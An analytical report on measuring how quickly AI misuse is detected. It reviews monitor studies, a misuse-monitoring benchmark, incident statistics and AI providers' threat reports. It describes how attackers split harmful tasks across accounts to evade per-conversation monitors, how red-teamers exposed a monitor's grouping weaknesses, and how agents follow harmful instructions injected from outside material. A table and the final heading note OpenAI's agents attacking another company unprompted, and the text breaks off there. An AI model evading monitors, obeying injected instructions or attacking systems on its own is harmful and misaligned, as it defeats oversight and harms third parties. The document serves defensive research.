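Most monitors check one conversation at a time, so they can miss an attack that someone spreads over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured how much these monitors miss and built one that checks for attacks across accounts.

The attacks in the study are difficult puzzles from hacking competitions. A weaker AI model that could not solve any of them alone solved 37% to 40% when it coordinated agents running GPT-5.2, none of which knew the whole task. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that was split up within one conversation, but only 20% of those spread across accounts. On average, it caught the single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, but reacted to those spread across accounts when they were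 almost complete.

The new monitor also gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It then compares the conversation with groups of similar earlier conversations from any account and adds it to the closest group. If the request's score or the sum of the group's highest scores is high enough, a second language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

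For example, suppose a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger this review, while the three highest scores in a group need to add up to 1.2. If three accounts send requests with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, a standard monitor would let each through. Together they reach 1.4, so the second model reads them. The monitor compares each request with summaries of the groups, which is much quicker than comparing it with every stored conversation, and about 99% of requests are barely delayed.

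Brown and colleagues hid the attacks in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
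| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helps in both cases, but Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table alone can't confirm this because the false-positive rates at the two traffic levels differ. There is good reason to expect it, though, because more harmless traffic puts more harmless conversations in the same groups as the attack, and some of them will look slightly suspicious.

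Suppose 2% of harmless conversations look slightly suspicious, and a group needs three such conversations to trigger a review. About one in 1,000 groups of ten harmless conversations would trigger a review by chance, compared with about one in three groups of 100. The provider has to raise the threshold to avoid many false alarms, and then misses attacks that produce only a few slightly suspicious conversations.

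In Brown and colleagues' example of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the monitor's false-positive rate of 1.47% would lead it to refuse about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. A popular AI service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If people had to check every refusal, the extra work would also slow their response to real attacks.

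Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. Unlike real attackers, they could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their conversations. They found that the monitor sometimes split one attack between neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that it kept ambiguous conversations in memory too long, which caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to reduce both problems, but they say it does not solve distributed misuse because a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

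### Scoring the attacks that a monitor misses

Brown and colleagues measure time to detect as the number of turns the attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. The time is zero if the monitor refuses the first harmful turn, and the attack's full length if the monitor never flags it. This penalises misses, which an average over only the detected attacks would leave out.

The resulting average mixes speed with the share of attacks caught. Suppose every attack lasts 60 turns, and a missed attack counts as 60. A monitor that catches eight in ten attacks after 10 turns and misses the other two then has the same average, 20 turns, as one that catches all ten after 20 turns.

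The study's main result on speed has the same ambiguity. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the linking monitor caught 85.0% of attacks with a time to detect of 25.4 turns, while the standard monitor caught 68.3% with a time to detect of 37.2 turns. The linking monitor flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations at this setting, and the standard monitor would have had to flag 9.01% to catch as many attacks. It is unclear which false-positive rate goes with the standard monitor's 37.2 turns.

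Brown and colleagues describe this as detecting misuse about 30% earlier. But if the two times are averages and the missed attacks lasted about 85 turns, both monitors could have taken about 15 turns to detect the attacks they caught. The whole difference would then come from one monitor catching more attacks. That would still be an improvement, but a modeller would enter it as a lower miss probability and leave the detection time unchanged.

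Survival analysis has a standard way to separate the two. If the event has not happened by the end of observation, the case is censored, meaning that the event time is recorded only as longer than the time observed. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, apply this to AI conversations, though they study wrong answers instead of misuse. They challenge nine models' correct answers for up to eight turns and record when each model first gives a wrong answer. A conversation that stays correct for all eight turns is censored.

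They calculate the hazard for each turn, h(t), which is the chance that the event happens at that turn if it has not happened before. The chance that it has still not happened after t turns is then:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The method could be applied to monitors by treating detection as the event. Suppose a monitor faces 100 attacks and detects 50 in the first ten turns. Another 20 finish undetected at turn ten, and 30 continue. In the next ten turns the monitor detects 15 of those 30, and the other 15 then finish undetected. It detects 65 attacks in total, but in each period it detects half of the attacks that were still running and undetected at the start, so it would have detected 75% by turn 20 if none had finished early.

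The 65% describes how the monitor did against these particular attacks. The hazard can be combined with a different distribution of attack times, such as that of a faster agent, to estimate how the monitor would do in that case. This estimate is only valid if attacks that finish early are as easy to detect as the others, which is doubtful when attackers trade speed against stealth.

### When is a flag on time?

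*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether a monitor's first flag comes at the right moment. It uses about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In others, the agent encounters a harmful instruction in outside material while working for an honest user. The rest include harmless tasks and cases where the agent refuses.

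Each harmful transcript is marked with a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that steals passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 25 is on time, while one at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

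A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window, and it may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 configurations. The table shows five of them on the split-up tasks, all using the same language model as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful tasks caught | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
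| The whole conversation | The combined intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked out of the conversation | How suspicious they are | 93% | 50% |
| Messages from the user and tools | The chance of a harmful goal | 94% | 14% |

The last monitor caught as large a share of tasks as the third, but the third flagged three times as many inside the window. When the harmful instruction came from outside, monitors that judged the agent's actions did much better, and 95% of the third monitor's first flags fell inside the window. Those windows were typically two messages long rather than ten, and nothing harmful happened before them.

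The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold for timing on the same transcripts they used to score it. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered the share inside the window by about 12 percentage points on average. They chose the threshold for the share caught separately, so subtracting one column from the other only roughly estimates how many flags were mistimed.

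### Is an early flag a mistake?

Almost all of the mistimed flags came before the window opened. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that the monitors had often flagged preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. In one case, nothing up to the flag was harmful.

An early flag looks like the best possible result under the timing rule used to measure defence success. If a provider ends the conversation at message 20, the agent never sends the password-stealing email at message 25, and the defence succeeds even though the monitor had weak grounds for suspicion. The harm to innocent users also seems limited, since every monitor in the table had to stay within the 10% limit on flagging harmless transcripts.

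However, a false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for ending conversations automatically. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 94% of those and 10% of the rest. Fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would then be harmful. A provider that blocked every flagged conversation would stop most misuse, but would also cut off a tenth of harmless conversations.

If a person reviews the flag first, they will see only preparation at message 20 and will probably let the conversation continue. Even though the flag was right about the user, it then helps only if the provider keeps the case open and watches more closely, so that the reviewer can act as soon as the agent does something harmful.

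An early flag therefore fits the definition of a first signal better than that of detection. To estimate the time of detection, a modeller should start with the time of the flag and add the delay until a person or another system has enough evidence to recognise misuse. Whether early flags lead to timely action matters a lot for the monitor that judges the agent's latest action, which catches 94% of harmful tasks in time if they all do and 43% if none do. That gap is much wider than the differences between most of the monitors in the share of tasks they catch.

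The start of the window is also uncertain. For the five monitors that Pramod and colleagues checked, counting flags up to four messages before the window opens as on time raised the on-time share by 14 to 27 percentage points. A language model labelled where most of these windows open. A different model also labelled 40 of the transcripts, and the two models' labels matched exactly on 67.5% of them.

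When the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to something harmful, most versions of the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, which is right for a monitor meant to stop harmful actions. But some of the flags would be correct for a provider trying to find people who misuse its system, since a customer who is refused help with a crime is likely to try again.

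### From turns to hours

A race between attacker and defender needs times, and both monitor studies count turns or messages. The conversion is simple if the turns take about the same time and the work can be divided evenly:

detection time = turns before detection × time per turn ÷ number of agents working at once

The time per turn is hard to estimate because an agent might answer in seconds, but a program it starts could run for an hour. The table converts Brown and colleagues' two results from turns to time using several assumed speeds. The slowest is a human pace of 37.5 minutes a step, based on AISI's estimate of 20 hours for 32 steps. It treats each step as one turn, although an agent may need many turns for a step.

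| Time per turn | Agents at once | Standard monitor (37.2 turns) | Linking monitor (25.4 turns) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 | 37 minutes | 25 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 minute | 5 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 37.5 minutes | 1 | 23 hours | 16 hours | 7 hours |

The same improvement in turns corresponds to seven hours when the attacker is a person and two minutes when it is a team of fast agents. The problem with missed attacks also affects these times, so they are scores converted into hours and do not show when a typical alarm sounds.

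Whether the improvement matters depends on the response time. Suppose an attack takes 85 turns of one minute each, and one monitor detects it at turn 37 and another at turn 25. The provider then has 48 minutes to contain it with the first monitor and 60 with the second, so the earlier detection changes the result only if the response takes between 48 and 60 minutes. A two-hour response, as in the freight company example, would be too late with either monitor, while automatic refusals of harmful requests within seconds would be in time even with the slower one. At the human pace, the provider would have at least 30 hours with either monitor.

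A modeller can avoid this guesswork if the experimenters record a timestamp for every turn. Slow turns may cluster at one stage of the attack, and multiplying the number of turns by the average time per turn would hide that. If the last turn before the harm takes an hour because a large file is being copied, a late flag may still leave enough time to stop the attack.

### After the flag

Neither monitor study covers much of what happens after a flag. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the system refuses the request immediately, so the response time is practically zero and no reviewer has to read the case, hesitate over it or hand it to a colleague. That is realistic for an automatic block, which is different from containing the misuse.

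Neither study measures the effect of bans. The six people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor used 1,159 user identities, nearly 200 each, and could open new sessions at will. Someone misusing a deployed system would lose time and perhaps money on every new account, a loss that Clymer and colleagues try to measure. The exercise leaves out this loss, so it probably makes persistence look easier than it is.

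It does provide some evidence about misusers who return. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, even when the attackers changed identities, because they reused variations of the same material. Within a single long conversation, more activity had this effect only in the early part. A banned customer who returns with his old material may therefore be easier to detect the second time, as long as the provider still stores the first attempt. The models that give every new attempt the same chance of detection would then be too pessimistic about catching repeat offenders, though not about catching those who start afresh.

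Neither study includes insiders. The harmless traffic came from general coding and web tasks, whereas an insider's misuse is hidden among the legitimate work of colleagues with similar jobs. In a company's security team, many people may send requests that look like parts of an attack, and a monitor that links accounts would group them all together. It might flag the whole team or, with a higher threshold, miss the one member who is stealing data. The students in the 1993 experiment are closer to insiders because they had legitimate accounts, but their administrator was hardly watching.

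## Estimating detection times from incident records

Controlled tests last hours or weeks, but some real intrusions go on for years. Companies that investigate intrusions and fraud record how long each case lasted before anyone noticed it, so a modeller can estimate detection times from their records instead of guessing. The records cover network intrusions and payroll fraud, not misuse of AI systems, and they include only cases that someone eventually noticed.

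### How long intruders stay

The intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had a median dwell time, from start to detection, of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). Victims noticed 52% of the intrusions themselves, and learned of 34% from outsiders and 14% from the attackers. The median dwell time was nine days when victims noticed the intrusion themselves and 25 when they learned of it from an outsider.

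Mandiant, which Google owns, investigates break-ins for clients and sells the kind of security testing it recommends in the report. Its sample consists of targeted attacks that its consultants investigated. A company that catches an intruder within an hour seldom needs to hire consultants, so the sample probably leaves out many of the fastest detections, along with every intrusion that nobody noticed.

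Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 to 14 days largely to long espionage operations and to North Koreans working in companies' IT departments, who count as insiders because an employer gave them their access. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. Since the overall median depends on the mix of cases, its rise doesn't show that defenders became slower. For the same reason, a modeller studying quick data theft should look for records of those thefts specifically.

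Dwell time, the time from break-in to discovery, also underestimates detection time when attackers announce themselves. They did so in 44% of ransomware cases, where criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment. The recorded dwell time then ends when the attack succeeds, before the company would have detected it.

Counting such cases as detections makes defenders look faster than they are. In the earlier memoryless example, attacks took 48 hours on average and detection took 12. If every attacker left a ransom note on finishing, the recorded dwell time would average 9.6 hours. If attacks then became ten times faster and the monitor stayed the same, that average would fall to 3.4 hours, while the share of attacks detected before the note would fall from 80% to 29%.

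For some purposes, dwell time also measures the wrong defender's detection time. In the freight company example, it would measure how long the freight company took to notice the intruder, but modelling the AI provider requires knowing how long the provider took to notice its customer's misuse.

### The shape of the distribution

A median dwell time of 14 days gives little information about the slowest cases. If dwell times were exponentially distributed, about 5% of intrusions would go undetected for more than 60 days. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, allows for more very long cases. With the same median and two-thirds of cases between 3 and 63 days, 17% would go undetected for more than 60 days.

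In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), Hannes Holm tested the exponential assumption using malware alarms from more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between compromises significantly better than an exponential one. For the time to a computer's first compromise, a Pareto distribution, which has an even longer tail, fitted better. The intervals tended to get shorter with each further compromise of the same computer.

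In the student experiments described earlier, the times between breaches looked exponential, but those students were attacking the system. An office computer might go months without malware and then catch it three times in a week because its user is careless. Holm's intervals are therefore a poor guide to how long an attack takes. They also don't measure detection times, because an alarm records when the software detected the malware but doesn't show when it arrived.

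Incident records are more useful for modelling how often cases arrive than for estimating detection times. If misuse comes in bursts, a response team will have longer queues than the standard formula predicts, because that formula assumes alerts arrive independently at a steady rate.

### Fraud by employees

Some of the most detailed records of insider incidents concern fraud. In *Insider Threat Study*, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) examined 67 insider frauds against American organisations, mostly in banking and finance. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat Center, used case files from the US Secret Service, and the Department of Homeland Security paid for the study.

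In the 47 cases with known dates, an average of almost 32 months passed between the first known fraudulent act and its detection. Victims then took nearly five more months on average to ask the police for help, although they had usually dismissed the employee by then.

Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, and those by other employees lasted 18. The two groups were about the same size, so the overall average should be about 26 months, not 32. The figures probably come from different subsets of the cases, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of them.

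Cummings and colleagues sorted the cases by duration and concluded that criminals who took a "low and slow" approach did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The longer time to detection is simply a result of how they sorted the cases. The longer half caused 25% more damage on average, but much less per month. The lower monthly damage fits the idea that thefts too small to attract attention take longer to detect.

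All but one of the 67 cases ended in a conviction. Cummings and colleagues warn that prosecuted cases may not be typical, because companies often avoid court when losses are small or when they fear bad publicity.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports newer figures from a much larger sample, 2,402 completed investigations in 143 countries and territories, as described by fraud examiners. Its publisher, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), is a professional body that trains and certifies fraud investigators, so it benefits when employers take fraud seriously. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, compared with 18 months in the 2016 edition.

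ACFE also publishes the distribution of durations, which makes it possible to check the exponential assumption.

| Duration before detection | Share of frauds | Exponential distribution with a median of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | 29% |
| 7–12 months | 23% | 21% |
| 13–18 months | 9% | 15% |
| 19–24 months | 13% | 10% |
| 25–36 months | 9% | 13% |
| 37–60 months | 8% | 9% |
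| More than 60 months | 5% | 3% |

The exponential distribution fits well enough for a first estimate. The dip at 13 to 18 months and the bump at 19 to 24 months may only be the result of examiners rounding to two years. Few frauds lasted more than five years, but the number is more than 50% higher than the distribution predicts.

Detection times are probably overstated across the whole distribution, because each examiner described the largest case they had investigated in the period, and larger frauds tend to last longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and over $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years. If an examiner had five cases with exponential durations, and the loss depended only on duration, the largest case would last 2.3 times the average. Losses also depend on other factors, so the real distortion should be smaller.

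Long frauds are also more likely to enter the records because auditors have more chances to find them. Lippmann and Riordan, in *Threat-Based Risk Assessment for Enterprise Networks*, give a formula for a similar problem, the chance that an attacker who scans a server at random intervals notices a flaw before someone repairs it:

chance of noticing = 1 − e^(−w/Δ)

Here w is how long the flaw is present and Δ is the average time between scans. If auditors check at random intervals averaging 12 months and can find a fraud only while it is going on, they will catch 22% of frauds that last three months and 95% of those that last three years.

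### Why fraud is only a rough guide to AI misuse

An employee who misuses an AI system has legitimate access, as most of the fraudsters did. But a typical fraud goes on for months because it consists of many small thefts. In the CERT sample, frauds that lasted at least 32 months involved an average of 58 thefts, excluding one extreme case with 756. Each theft gives the employer another chance to notice, and even late detection prevents further thefts. An employee who uses an AI agent to copy a customer database may need to do it only once, and could finish in an afternoon.

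People also notice missing money. Audits uncovered 41% of the frauds studied by Cummings and colleagues, and customers were the first to notice 30%. In ACFE's sample, 43% of frauds were detected through tips. Copying data leaves the original in place, so customers and auditors may have no loss to notice.

An AI system can log every request for software to check, but Cummings and colleagues knew of software helping to detect the fraud in only 6% of their cases. In ACFE's sample, the median fraud lasted seven months when automated transaction monitoring detected it, 12 when a tip did, and 24 when the police informed the victim. Monitoring probably speeds up detection, but these figures can't show by how much, because the frauds that software catches may be easier to notice.

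Ratios between detection times may carry over to AI misuse better than the times themselves. In both samples, managers' frauds lasted about 1.8 times as long as other employees' frauds. The averages were 33 months for managers and 18 for other employees in one sample, and the medians were 14 and 8 months in the other. A modeller could start by assuming that misuse by senior staff takes about 1.8 times as long to detect as misuse by other staff, then check how much the results depend on that assumption.

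### Why slow cases are missing

Even an accurate record is misleading if an analyst uses it too soon. Suppose 1,000 incidents start at an even rate over a calendar year, and their detection times are exponential with a mean of 200 days. On 31 December, the record contains only the 540 incidents detected so far. Their average detection time is 90 days, less than half the true mean.

The later an incident starts, the faster someone must detect it for it to enter the record. If the record closes on 31 December, an incident that starts on 1 January is included if someone detects it within a year, but one that starts on 1 December must be detected within a month.

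| Start of incident | Share detected by year's end | Average detection time in the record |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 80% | 119 days |
| April–June | 68% | 93 days |
| July–September | 49% | 62 days |
| October–December | 20% | 28 days |

Detection speed stayed the same throughout the year, but the record makes it look as if detection became four times faster. If the analyst waited another two years, about 99% of the incidents would be in the record and the bias would almost disappear. But by then, the provider might have replaced both its models and its monitors.

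Grouping incidents by year of detection, as Mandiant does with its investigations, avoids this problem if incidents start at a steady rate. If misuse is growing, detection times still look too short, because recent incidents outnumber older ones and, of the recent ones, the record includes only those detected quickly. If misuse doubled every six months, a true mean detection time of 200 days would appear as 114 days. This matters for AI services because they are young and growing fast.

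An analyst who can't wait for more data can correct the average detection time by calculating what the record would look like for different true means and choosing the mean that best matches the actual record. This method assumes that detection times are exponentially distributed and that new incidents occur at a steady rate.

| True mean | Average in the record after one year |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 67 days |
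| 200 days | 90 days |
| 400 days | 104 days |
| Far longer than a year | Almost 122 days |

An average of 90 days in the record therefore implies a true mean detection time of 200 days. But this correction is unreliable for slow monitors, because their recorded averages are similar even when their true means are far apart. With only 30 recorded cases, chance could easily raise the average from 90 to 104 days, which would double the estimate to 400 days.

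### Open cases and lost beginnings

Survival analysis works for incident records as well as for monitor tests. Open cases, here the incidents still undetected at the end of the year, are censored, so the analyst knows only a minimum for their detection times. If times are exponential, the estimate is simple:

mean detection time = total days observed in all cases ÷ number of detections

In the example, the 540 detected incidents contribute about 48,400 days. The other 460 had been running for an average of 130 days by the end of the year and contribute about 59,700 more. Dividing the total of 108,100 by 540 gives the true mean of 200 days.

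The method is hard to apply to detection times because the analyst must know about 460 incidents that nobody has detected. It suits response times better, because a provider knows which cases it has detected but not yet contained. It does work for detection times when the provider planted the incidents itself as tests and knows when each one began.

Incident records sometimes lack a start date. According to Mandiant, intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers lasting access to a network, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so investigators often can't tell how the intruder got in. An AI provider that keeps conversations for 30 days would have the same problem with misuse that goes undetected for longer than that.

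Suppose detection takes 200 days on average, and investigators can look back only 30 days. The first harmful act would be older than the logs in 86% of the cases they detect. If they used the oldest surviving record as the start, they would report an average of 28 days. They should record these cases as "at least 30 days", and the formula above would recover the true mean, provided that detection times are exponentially distributed. A provider may keep flagged conversations for longer, which would help with some of these cases.

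### Misuse that nobody detects

None of these corrections gives the miss probability. Suppose one provider faces 1,000 incidents in a year and eventually detects them all, while another faces 1,250 and never detects a fifth of them. If the incidents that are eventually detected take 200 days on average to detect at both providers, each will have about 540 cases in its record at the end of the year, with the same distribution of detection times. No one could tell from the records which provider misses a fifth of its incidents.

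A second source of information, such as reports from victims, can help estimate how much misuse a monitor misses. If victims report 50 cases to a provider and its monitor had already caught 40 of them, the monitor missed a fifth of the misuse that victims reported. It may miss a much larger share of unreported misuse, since misuse that is hard for victims to notice may also be hard for a monitor to detect.

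Researchers can also search old data for attacks that nobody noticed when they happened. Bilge and Dumitraș did this with data from the security company Symantec to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before its public disclosure. Dumitraș reports that the data came from 11 million computers and that 18 such attacks lasted a median of eight months. That is a lower bound, because the attacks may have started before they first appeared in the data. Eleven of the flaws were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks, so a list of known cases would have missed most of them. An AI provider that deletes most conversations after 30 days can't search back eight months.

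Planting test cases is a more direct method. The provider has testers misuse the system in realistic but harmless ways, such as attacking a dummy company's servers, and doesn't tell the reviewers. If 40 of 200 planted cases go undetected, the estimated miss probability is 20%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Mandiant similarly advises companies to measure how long their security teams take to detect and respond to simulated attacks.

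The provider has to run the test long enough to distinguish slow detection from none. If its monitor detects every case eventually but takes 200 days on average, 86% of cases would still be undetected at the end of a 30-day test. A test that short is enough only if detection depends on logs that the provider deletes after 30 days, because the monitor is unlikely to detect a case after its logs are deleted.

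Planted cases measure the miss probability only for misuse that resembles them. Imitating an insider is especially hard because the tester's activity has to blend in with the work of a real job. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which MITRE employees volunteered to play malicious or benign insiders. Both groups looked for similar information but behaved somewhat differently. A provider could use the same design to test whether its monitor can tell a malicious employee from a colleague who has a good reason to make the same requests.

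### The data that AI providers would have to publish

To estimate detection and response times, outsiders would need the dates of the first harmful act, the first signal, detection and containment for each case. They would also need to know who noticed the misuse and whether the misuser was an insider. A published record might look like this at the end of July, with the attack on the freight company as its first case.

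| Case | First harmful act | First signal | Detection | Containment | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, own account | 2 March, 09:00 | 2 March, 09:05 | 2 March, 15:00 | 2 March, 17:00 | Automated review |
| Outsider, stolen account | Before 3 April, the date of the oldest log | 10 April | 3 May | 3 May | Account's owner |
| Insider | 1 June | 1 June | 20 July | Not yet | Colleague |
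| Planted test | 5 June | None | Not yet | Not yet | Nobody |

Every row is useful, even those with missing dates. Detection took six hours in the attack on the freight company and at least 30 days for the stolen account, where a signal had gone unnoticed for 23 days. For the insider, detection took 49 days and the response has lasted 11 days so far. The planted test has gone undetected for 56 days. If the provider published only complete cases, only the freight company case would remain, and the provider would appear to detect misuse within hours.

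Whether a defence succeeds also depends on the attack time, so the provider should report how far each attack had got when it was detected and, where possible, when it would have become too late to prevent the harm.

Publishing every case would be impractical for a company like Anthropic, which bans millions of accounts. A random sample of 2,000 cases would be enough to estimate, for example, what share were detected within a day, give or take about two percentage points. The sample has to be random because the cases a company chooses to write about are probably its more interesting or successful ones. A provider would also need to sample insider misuse separately, since a sample of all bans might contain hardly any cases of it.

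Some dates will be hard to obtain. Even with police files and interviews with investigators, Cummings and colleagues could date the milestones in only 47 of 67 cases. An AI provider's automatic logs help, but if its customers store the data and handle the flags themselves, those customers will have to supply the dates of detection and containment.

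## Timelines of incidents at AI developers

No AI provider seems to publish timelines for a random sample of its misuse cases. Their threat reports describe the operations they consider most notable and rarely give dates. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's threat reports of November 2025 and September 2026 give dates for only a handful of operations and don't give a complete timeline for any of them.

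The table lists the cases with the most usable dates. It includes a theft by a Google employee and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. Cells are empty where the published account lacks the information.

| Case | First harmful act | First signal | Detection | Containment | Who noticed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (outsiders) | | | Mid-September 2025 | Bans over the next ten days | Anthropic | When the campaign began; when each account was closed |
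| Paid influence network (outsiders) | | 11 September 2025 | | December 2025 or later | Anthropic | Date of the ban |
| Activist using stolen keys (outsider) | Spring 2026 | | | | | Exact dates; what ended a month of misuse |
| Virology platform (outsiders) | | May 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026, but the operator returned within days | Automated classifier | When the platform first used Claude |
| Drone swarm software (outsiders) | Mid-May 2026 | | | By August 2026 | Anthropic | Dates of detection and ban |
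| Surveillance platform (outsiders) | | | | June 2026 | Anthropic | When the work began |
| Linwei Ding at Google (insider, theft of files) | May 2022 | May 2022 | December 2023 | Late December 2023 | Google | When Google first noticed an upload |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (no misuser) | 11 July 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 19 to 29 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | What staff did after a sighting in late May |

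### Misuse from outside

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

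Anthropic seems never to have published the date the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took. According to its report, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. There is also evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had achieved their goals, so detection probably came too late for some victims.

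The report gives more detail about how long attacks take. In one example, Claude took 1 to 4 hours to find a weakness and exploit it, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract a database, and human review took 5 to 20 minutes. Together these two stages take roughly 3 to 10.5 hours. A whole intrusion takes longer, partly because the attackers also have to collect passwords and move through the network. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

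A user whose account stayed open until the tenth day could have completed both stages more than 20 times. But Anthropic may have closed most of the accounts on the first day. Without a date for each ban, the response time could be anything up to ten days.

The same problem affects cases involving stolen API keys, which let a program use Claude at the key owner's expense. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, used one stolen key for about three weeks. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so three weeks would be long enough for more than 160 such attacks in a row.

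The three weeks can be modelled as detection time plus response time only if Anthropic or the key's owner ended the misuse. The thieves may have moved on to another key, in which case nobody detected the misuse while it lasted. The activist in the table, who attacked European political parties and media, used stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic does not explain what ended the misuse in either case.

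A exact detection date can still be ambiguous. Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", when a network of fake news websites published almost identical articles within three minutes. If investigators noticed this on the day, at least 81 days passed before the ban, because Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards. If they found the articles later, while reconstructing the network's history, 11 September is only the date the articles appeared, and the date of detection is unknown.

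Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in the September 2026 report after tips from outsiders, one from a group that investigates Russian propaganda and the other from OpenAI. This share is lower than among Mandiant's clients, but nine selected cases are too few for a firm comparison.

### Bans that came too late or did not last

The outcome of a case is sometimes clearer than its dates. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the system runs on the customer's own computers with other models, so the ban did not affect it. The surveillance platform in the table was still in a pilot when Anthropic banned its developer, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the platform's later stages against real targets. A modeller could count the first case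 as a failed defence and the second as a probable success without knowing any of the dates.

The virology case shows why containment is hard to define. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated, found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of researchers, and banned all the associated accounts that month. The operator regained access within days. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published its report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates to 10 September.

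Response time is a poor measure for persistent operators like this one, because the time they need to return after a ban can matter more than how quickly the ban comes. Suppose a provider bans him after 20 days of use, he takes three days to return, and this keeps happening. He then has access 87% of the time. Banning him after ten days instead would reduce that only to 77%, while increasing the time he needs to return from three days to 20 would reduce it to 50%.

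Anthropic reports that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The accounts, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, were collecting Claude's answers to train other models. Counting each account as a separate case would give thousands of successful containments, even though the operation continued.

### An insider at Google

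No public case of an insider misusing a frontier model seems to have usable dates. The case of Anthropic's contractors comes closest. Their access path stayed open for weeks, but we can't tell from this when someone first used it to do harm.

Among insider cases at AI developers, the one with the best-documented dates is a theft of files rather than misuse of a model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the chips and software the company uses to train its AI. According to a 2024 federal indictment, he uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

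Google first noticed his uploads in early December 2023, when he uploaded more files. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. It then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

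The first signal in that history dated from May 2022, about 19 months before Google recognised the theft. Google then responded quickly, as one would expect with an employee, but by then the stolen files had been outside its control for at least seven months.

Misuse of a model could also appear in the logs long before anyone looks for it. However, Ding's 19 months would be a poor estimate of the time to detection, because automated monitors may check an employee's requests to a model as they arrive.

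### Agents that nobody told to attack

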